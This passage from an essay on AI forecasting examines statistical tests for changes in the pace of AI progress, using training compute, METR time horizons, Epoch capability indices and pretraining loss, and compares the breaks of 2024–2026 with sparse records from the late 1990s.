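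Kautz and Boi Faltings both said that machines had already reached or passed human level in constraint satisfaction twenty years before, so there was no remaining distance to forecast. Other fields are harder to judge. Meese studied vision in people, so the answer of 5% may describe how well scientists understand human vision rather than how well machines see. Researchers in knowledge representation traditionally designed explicit schemes for storing facts, but language models learn facts from text without one. Whether the field has advanced or been bypassed by other methods depends on whether it aimed to build a machine that knows things or to design a good scheme.

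Robotics has probably progressed more slowly than language. In 2016 researchers' median estimate was 5.6 years until a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, and in 2023 researchers still placed it in the future. But Dollar had put twenty years of progress in grasping at under 1%, so even modest gains since 2014 would be a faster pace.

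## When do later measurements show a change of pace?

Records of AI progress are much better for the years since 2010 than for the 1990s, and several groups have searched the newer records for a change of pace. Their results help show how large a change in the late 1990s would have to be to count as a turning point.

### One line or two

The usual test compares two descriptions of the same scores. In the simpler one, ability y rises in a straight line over time t:

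y = a + b × t

In the other, the line bends at a date T:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero until T, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. The pace changes if c is not zero. Researchers can also fit two lines that need not meet, which allows for a one-off jump at the break.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because c can be zero. To make the comparison fair, researchers penalise the extra parameters. One common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

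BIC = n × ln(E/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, k the number of parameters and E the sum of the squared errors. The description with the lower BIC is preferred. A bend adds two parameters, the change of slope and its date, so it is preferred only if it reduces E by at least 26% with 20 data points, or by at least 41% with eight.

A more demanding test is to compare how well the two lines predict later scores. A researcher fits both lines to the scores available in, say, June 2024, measures each line's error over the next six months, then adds the next score and repeats the process. If the bend only fits noise, the bent line will usually predict worse than the straight one.

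### Dates chosen in hindsight

A break needs stronger evidence if someone chose its date after looking at the data. Suppose the pace never changed and a test has a 5% chance of producing a false break at any given date. Someone who tried 20 dates would find at least one break 64% of the time if the results were independent. Results for neighbouring dates are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

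Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, generated artificial test scores for models that improved at a constant rate, then had a program choose the best date for a break in the trend. The program falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Even if such a program never missed a real acceleration, a detection should raise someone's confidence that one had occurred from 50% to only about 72%.

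Fitting a trend with a single bend can also suggest a sudden change of pace when the true trend is a smooth curve. If ability grows with the square of time, the best-fitting bend falls in the middle of the record. It would fall in 2022 for a record from 2019 to 2025, and in 2025 if the record ran to 2031. As with the lists of milestones, a start date that stays the same as new data arrive is better evidence of a real change than one that moves.

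### Training compute

The clearest break is in training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a system. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 300,000-fold in a little over five years. In 2019 OpenAI added older systems going back to 1959, whose training compute had doubled about every two years.

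In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 123 systems. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Around 2015, companies also began to train very large models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time.

Both teams dated the break to about the same time, but they disagreed about its size. Doubling every 3.4 months means growth of more than elevenfold a year, while doubling every six months means fourfold growth. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of systems. OpenAI followed a small number of record-breaking runs, and its series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used an exceptional amount of compute.

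Sevilla and colleagues also chose which systems counted as notable, using signs such as more than a thousand citations or a record score. Their series is therefore a list of milestones with a measurement for each. This makes it far more informative than a bare list, but it omits systems that attracted little attention or whose builders never described their training. Only about twenty of the systems date from before 2010, too few to rule out a moderate change of pace in the 1990s.

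Still, those systems don't obviously show the long freeze that Moravec described. If AI programs had stayed at the same computing speed until 1990, training compute should have been fairly flat until then, unless researchers ran their programs for longer. Hanson's objection may explain the difference, since the famous systems may have been the ones that ran on unusually large computers.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, much as it had since 2010. It is less clear whether that pace has continued, because companies now rarely publish the figures. One exception is in 机器之心's Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), where Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable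 of their time.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year from there, the leading models would have used between 1.3 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 operations by 2026, more than ten times McCandlish's limit. Other companies may have trained larger models, but a forecaster who assumed that ability follows training compute would have badly misjudged Anthropic's.

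### The break of 2024

Training compute is a resource, so a break in its growth trend does not show that abilities improved faster. The abilities of recent models are hard to track because the models often reach top scores on a new test within a year or two, which leaves too short a record to show a change of pace.

Ho and colleagues got around this by joining 38 tests together. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

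score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

The number s describes how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Chess ratings use the same kind of formula, with opponents in place of tests. Models scored on both an old test and a new one connect the two, so the scale can continue after the old test becomes too easy.

On this scale, the capability of the best models rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set. Given the program's many false alarms, this result would be fairly weak evidence by itself.

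METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, counted in the time a person needs rather than the time the model works.

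METR's original paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every seven months since 2019, but about every four months in 2024 and early 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the later pace is 1.75 times the earlier one. Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting a score in their units, C, into a time horizon proportional to e^(3.69 × C). With this formula, their two slopes correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to METR's figures. The agreement is only partly independent evidence, because they fitted the formula to METR's results for some of the same models.

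The time horizons are uncertain, but their growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. An error as large as the usual differences between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, which could make the growth rate wrong too.

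The most thorough check is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures. The curves included a straight line, a bent line, separate lines for two kinds of model, and several smooth curves that get steeper over time. Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted scores up to six months ahead. It also checked that the results did not depend on companies releasing models more often.

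| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many tests on one scale, using the method of Ho and colleagues | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics tests | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 | Programming with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

Fitting one line to "reasoning" models and another to the rest gave the best predictions across the first three measures. Companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train reasoning models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview, appeared in September 2024. In Epoch AI's analysis, these models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

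On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Companies may not have trained their models for such restricted conditions, or the record may be too short to show a change, since it covers only about a year before reasoning models arrived. The three measures on which progress sped up depend mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. So the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

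Epoch AI's result may also explain why the break that Ho and colleagues found came five months before o1-preview. A program that must fit two connected lines cannot show a jump. Instead, it moves the bend earlier by the size of the jump divided by the change in slope. Here the slope changed by 0.337 units a year, so a jump of only 0.14 units in September would put the bend in April. A jump of this size is quite plausible, because Ho and colleagues found the same difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

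A few scores on Epoch AI's index fit the same pattern. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o (May 2024) and 149 for o3 (April 2025), a gain of 22 points in eleven months. In a slightly different version of the index, Epoch AI puts o3 at 147 and the best model of March 2026 at 159, a gain of 12 points. The second gain is about half as large over nearly the same length of time, as one would expect if the first included a jump.

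Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape of the acceleration, because several smooth curves predicted about as well on individual measures. But the first METR paper, the joined tests and the April 2026 analysis all place the change in roughly 2024, even though the last had another year of data.

### The S-curve alternative

A run of rapid progress may also be the steep part of an S-shaped curve that is about to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits such a curve to METR's time horizons and puts its steepest point in June 2025, already in the past. METR had dismissed S-curves because it saw no sign of a slowdown.

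The disagreement comes partly from the choice of scale. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error of 10% counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. On their scale, an error of 10% is half a minute for a model with a five-minute horizon and half an hour for one with a five-hour horizon. Because the method squares the errors, the second error counts 3,600 times as much. The last few models therefore largely determine the curve.

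They also proposed a more interesting model, in which overall ability is the product of two parts:

time horizon = g × B × (1 + h × R)

B is the ability of the basic language model, and R is the additional ability from reasoning. Each follows an S-curve, while g and h are constants. Because the parts are multiplied, the product can keep growing almost exponentially when a new technique takes over as an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues proved that this happens for a series of evenly spaced S-curves, until the last one flattens.

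Their estimates put the steepest growth in basic ability in November 2024 and in reasoning ability in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off unless there is another breakthrough. They presented it as a plausible alternative rather than a firm prediction, and acknowledged that they tested it only on the data used to fit it.

Five months of later evidence count against a plateau. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported continued rapid gains in November. These gains have become harder to measure because METR's older tasks could not give reliable time horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, and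 models did less well on those requiring judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even so, overlapping S-curves could explain a speed-up in a single field in the 1990s. If progress has always come from one technique taking over from another, a field could speed up and slow down repeatedly without any change in the long-run pace.

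### Two breaks in 2026

In November 2026 METR published two analyses that suggest another change of pace. For one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

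The main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. These estimates all show a speed-up, but its size is much less certain.

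It is also unclear how much of the change was a one-time jump rather than faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic had introduced Mythos, a new family of larger models, during the faster period. METR had ruled out a jump with no change in the growth rate, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted the published points quite well.

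METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a post written after METR's report, on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). In this account, the 2024 break occurred in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

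If Anthropic sped up because it caught up on a technique, its pace should stay near the new rate. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, and OpenAI should speed up a second time.

OpenAI does appear to have sped up again, though on a different measure. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use methods such as reinforcement learning. The standard measure of the first stage is loss, also called log-perplexity:

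loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next)

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code. Loss is lower when a model gives the correct fragments of text higher probabilities. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

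gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this was mostly catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This would make the change similar to the jump in integer programming around 1998, when developers cleared a backlog of published theory. At the new rate, six months of progress equals about three and a half years at the old one, so two years at the old rate is not a large enough backlog. But the stall itself lowered the old rate, which makes this comparison unfair to gw's explanation.

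Some of the apparent speed-up may also come from how progress was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so a switch to them after GPT-4 could have hidden some of the early progress and made the later slope look steeper. OpenAI also acknowledges that the set of code is small.

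Loss and capability measurements differ on when progress sped up. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period that includes the capability break of 2024. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, although their capability scores differed by 22 points. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

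The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke sharply from its trend but the combined capability measures did not. To explain this gap, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a long series of output fragments, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The acceleration would be dated to 2026 from the loss record alone and to 2024 from test scores alone.

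### A change in kind or in budget?

Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues suspect in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* that the more interesting question is whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget". They doubt that curves of test scores can answer it. Test scores alone probably can't, but combining them with records of compute narrows the possible answers.

Ho and colleagues estimated how capability depends on training compute F and on the quality of the algorithms, q:

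C = 0.168 × ln(F) + q

The best models gained 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.30 came from better algorithms. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's separate estimate of four- to fivefold.

In 2024, capability began to rise by an extra 0.337 units a year. By the same formula, training compute alone could have produced this only if its yearly growth factor had become about seven times as large, rising from 4.5 to more than 30. The coefficient of 0.168 is uncertain, and the values that Ho and colleagues found for different families of models would change that sevenfold increase to anything from 5-fold to 17-fold. Nothing in the compute record suggests such an increase, so a larger training budget is not enough to explain the faster rise in capability.

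This evidence for a change in kind isn't conclusive. Reasoning models also use a far larger budget of computing power while answering, and Epoch AI points out that this budget, reinforcement learning and reasoning all increased within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. The 1990s present the same difficulty, since researchers got statistical methods and faster computers at nearly the same time. However, Ho and colleagues could compare models built by the same method with different amounts of compute, and few such comparisons exist for the 1990s.

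### Could these tests be run on 1985–2010?

Fitting a bent line requires only regular scores on a stable scale. Chess has such scores, but face recognition has just five test results from 1993 to 2010. A bent line has four parameters, so it would closely fit almost any five results.

The less often a field's progress was measured, the more accurate the measurements must be to show a change of pace. Suppose a field's pace doubled in 1997 and somebody had measured its best system every year from 1985 to 2009. A significance test at the usual 5% level could detect the change if the typical error in a score was no more than about four years' worth of progress. With measurements only every five years, the limit would be about a year and a half's worth. Many of the surviving records are closer to the second case, and they often start too late as well.

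The year 1997 comes from a chess match, so it was not chosen to fit the scores in fields such as speech recognition. A researcher could therefore test those scores for a change of pace in 1997 without correcting for a search across many dates. This does not apply to integer programming or logical satisfiability, which are well documented partly because of their breakthroughs around that time.

Joining tests would be harder. Ho and colleagues used only models that had been tested on at least four benchmarks, whereas a speech recogniser from 1995 was usually tested on one or two, and its successors were tested on new recordings. A historian could fill some of the gaps by running old programs on archived tests, as Biere and colleagues did with satisfiability solvers. In most fields this would require working copies of pre-1990 systems, the original test material, and records of how much computing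 each system used. The results would still not cover abilities that nobody had tried to test.

The later breaks at least give an idea of what a turning point looks like:

| Date of change | Measure | Before | After | How many times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Training compute | Doubled every 20 months | Doubled every 6 months | 3.3 |
| 2024 | Capability on joined tests | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
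| 2024 | METR's time horizon | Doubled every 7 months | Doubled every 4 months | 1.75 |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's capability index | – | – | 1.9, or 1.1 to 2.9 by other methods |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell 0.022 a year | Fell 0.156 a year | 7.1 |

The late 1990s fall in the middle of the period when training compute grew slowly, and there is no visible change in its growth rate during those years. Progress in computer chess did not speed up, and errors in recognising broadcast speech fell no faster than the rate researchers had reported a few years earlier. If the pace of progress across AI had doubled, as it did in 2024, these records should show some sign of it.

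Face recognition does show a change of that size, but it came later. On the logarithmic scale that Ho and colleagues use, the odds of a correct match grew 1.8 times as fast from 2002 to 2006 as in the five years before, or 2.7 times as fast after correcting for the easier photographs in 2002. Any general change in the late 1990s looks minor compared with these breaks, although a large one could have occurred in a field that nobody was measuring.
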